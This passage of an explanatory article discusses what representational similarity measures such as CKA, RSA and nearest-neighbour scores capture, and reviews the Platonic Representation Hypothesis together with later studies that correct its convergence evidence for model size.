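Dividing by the corresponding averages for each system with itself gives CKA exactly. The same argument with a different penalty gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis. Procrustes distance is stricter. If it is small, the readouts must agree closely on average, but they can also agree closely when it is large if the mismatch is spread over many dimensions.

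For the rectified copy of independent normal units, the CKA of 0.73 is therefore an average over targets, most of which no real task would require. Agreement on a particular target can be much better or worse. For a single unit with activity $z$, a linear reader of the original recovers all of the variance in $z$ but none of the variance in $|z|$, the distance from the mean. A linear reader of the rectified copy recovers 73% of the variance in $z$ and 27% of the variance in $|z|$.

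A strictly monotone copy of a representation keeps all the information, but it can make something linearly readable that wasn't before. For example, narrower tuning allowed a weighted sum to pick out vertical motion. A lower similarity score for the copy is therefore correct if the aim is to compare what the next layer can read linearly, but misleading if it is to compare information.

Almudévar and Ortega make the choice of reader explicit by measuring usable information, which is how much access to the representation lowers the smallest prediction error that a given class of readers can achieve. For the exponential copy with $\sigma = 2$, a linear reader recovers 7% of the variance in the original unit, while a reader that can first take logarithms recovers all of it.

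On this account, a measure's invariances correspond to a class of downstream readouts. For CKA and RSA, these are readouts that can only rotate and scale the representation, although the evidence for this is the correlation found in fully connected networks rather than a theorem.

Similarity also depends on how detailed the target is. Almudévar and Ortega stitched pairs of networks trained to sort photographs into 100 classes. The stitched networks kept a larger share of their normal accuracy when they only had to distinguish 20 broad groups of classes. Stitching pairs of layers with low representational similarity often preserved more than 95% of the accuracy.

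### When the activation function has to match

A researcher who wants to know how a network computes needs a stricter standard than equal information. Under that standard, the activation function must also match, because it determines how a change in one unit's input affects the rest of the network.

Two networks can have matching scores but respond differently to stimulation. For example, a unit in one network might apply softplus and a unit in the other tanh, with both always receiving the same input. Both functions are strictly increasing, so the units rank all stimuli identically and matching them by rank gives a perfect score. If an experimenter stimulates both units and raises their input from 3 to 4, the softplus output rises by 0.97 and the tanh output by 0.004, so the tanh unit passes almost none of the change to the next layer.

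A measure that is invariant to every monotone function is too permissive for this purpose. The Zippering Transform is more selective because it allows only for the distortion that a specified activation function causes.

Bertram and colleagues regard RSA and CKA as evidence about what can be read from a population, and recommend a separate measure of how its units are organised. The measure they propose has not yet passed a test against known circuits. It is also not invariant to monotone distortion, because a steep function changes the distances between units' response profiles. Because it compares only the shapes of the two clouds of response profiles, ten clusters of units for ten digits could match ten clusters for something else.

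### Do models converge on one representation?

What a match establishes matters most for a broad claim about AI models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a deeper reality.

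Their main evidence comes from a nearest-neighbour score. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to the vision model. For its caption, they found the ten most similar captions according to the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

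$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in representation $X$. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

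The score uses only the order of the distances from each stimulus. It is therefore invariant to any strictly monotone function of the distances, even a different function for each stimulus. Spearman RSA is invariant to fewer transformations because it also compares the distances between unrelated pairs of stimuli. Like Spearman RSA, the score is not invariant to a monotone function applied to each unit. In the three-stimulus example at the start, taking logarithms changed the chair's nearest neighbour from the house to the face. In a very wide layer with random weights and inputs of equal length, however, applying a monotone function to each unit preserves the order of all the distances, so the neighbours stay the same.

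Huh and colleagues' theory predicts much more than shared neighbours. They consider an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and one text. Certain models that learn which observations occur together would then arrive at

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = K(a,b) + c$$

where $K(a,b)$ measures how much more often events $a$ and $b$ occur together than chance would predict, and $c$ is a constant. $K$ is the same for images and text. The constant cancels when we compute distances, so all the distances between events would be equal in the two models, and CKA and Procrustes would also report a perfect match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) arranges such criteria by strength, from shared neighbours to stricter kinds of agreement. Evidence for a weak criterion does not establish a stronger one.

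### Neighbours without distances

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether the convergence between models' representations remains after correcting for model size. Larger models have wider layers, which raise CKA even between unrelated representations when there are few stimuli. They also have more layers, and studies usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so larger models have more chances of a high score.

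The correction shuffles the pairing between images and captions many times and repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. If $\tau$ is a score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

For instance, a CKA of 0.92 would shrink to 0.2 if the threshold were 0.90.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how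 far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how much we can learn even from nearest neighbours. Among only 1,024 items, a car photograph's nearest neighbour may just be the only other vehicle, so they searched larger collections of up to 15 million items.

| Items to search | Score with $k = 10$ | Score with $k = 1$ |
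|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Agreement between two models of the same kind of data stayed stable, so searching a larger collection does not by itself destroy a match. Agreement between vision and language also stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of all items. Koepke and colleagues infer that images and text share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. They consider the "local" agreement that survived the shuffling test coarse too, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection. They also found that agreement rises as language models improve but levels off for recent ones.

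*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global similarity is the wrong one. The nearest-neighbour score is more local than CKA, but it also ignores the sizes of distances. To separate these two differences, the paper compares minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all the items by adding links from shortest to longest, skipping any link between items that are already connected. It covers the whole collection but depends only on the order of the distances.

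After the shuffling correction, the share of links that two trees had in common still tended to rise with model capacity, as the nearest-neighbour score did. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of shared links to agree, both trends weakened and then flattened. They gave each shared link a weight of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X - \log \tilde D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tilde D$ is the distance relative to the long distances in the same model and $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. They used tolerances of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001.

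The two smaller tolerances are so strict that a monotone distortion alone could fail them. For example, if the stimuli have equal length in a high-dimensional space, a very wide layer with random weights and its ReLU copy have all their distances in the same order, so the neighbours and the trees match perfectly. But for two stimuli with a cosine of 0.5, the relative distance changes by about 7%, which gives a weight of 0.93 at a tolerance of 1 but only 0.001 at a tolerance of 0.01.

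Models that disagree about the distances between stimuli may still organise them in related ways, because their distances may differ partly by a monotone function. Spearman RSA with the same shuffling correction would help to test this, since it would stay high if a monotone function were the only difference.

The replies have mostly refined the hypothesis. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, Brbić calls the original authors' response to the correction "very constructive". *Reality and Practice* accepts the observed convergence but disputes the Platonic interpretation, because the mathematics concerns only relations between items and the statistics of the data.

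None of these scores depends on what individual units do. Rotating a representation leaves the distances between stimuli unchanged, so two models could have the same nearest neighbours for every stimulus and still differ as the clustered and ordinary digit networks did. Evidence that models converge at the level of units has to come from other work, such as the research on "Rosetta neurons" that Huh and colleagues cite. These units respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models.
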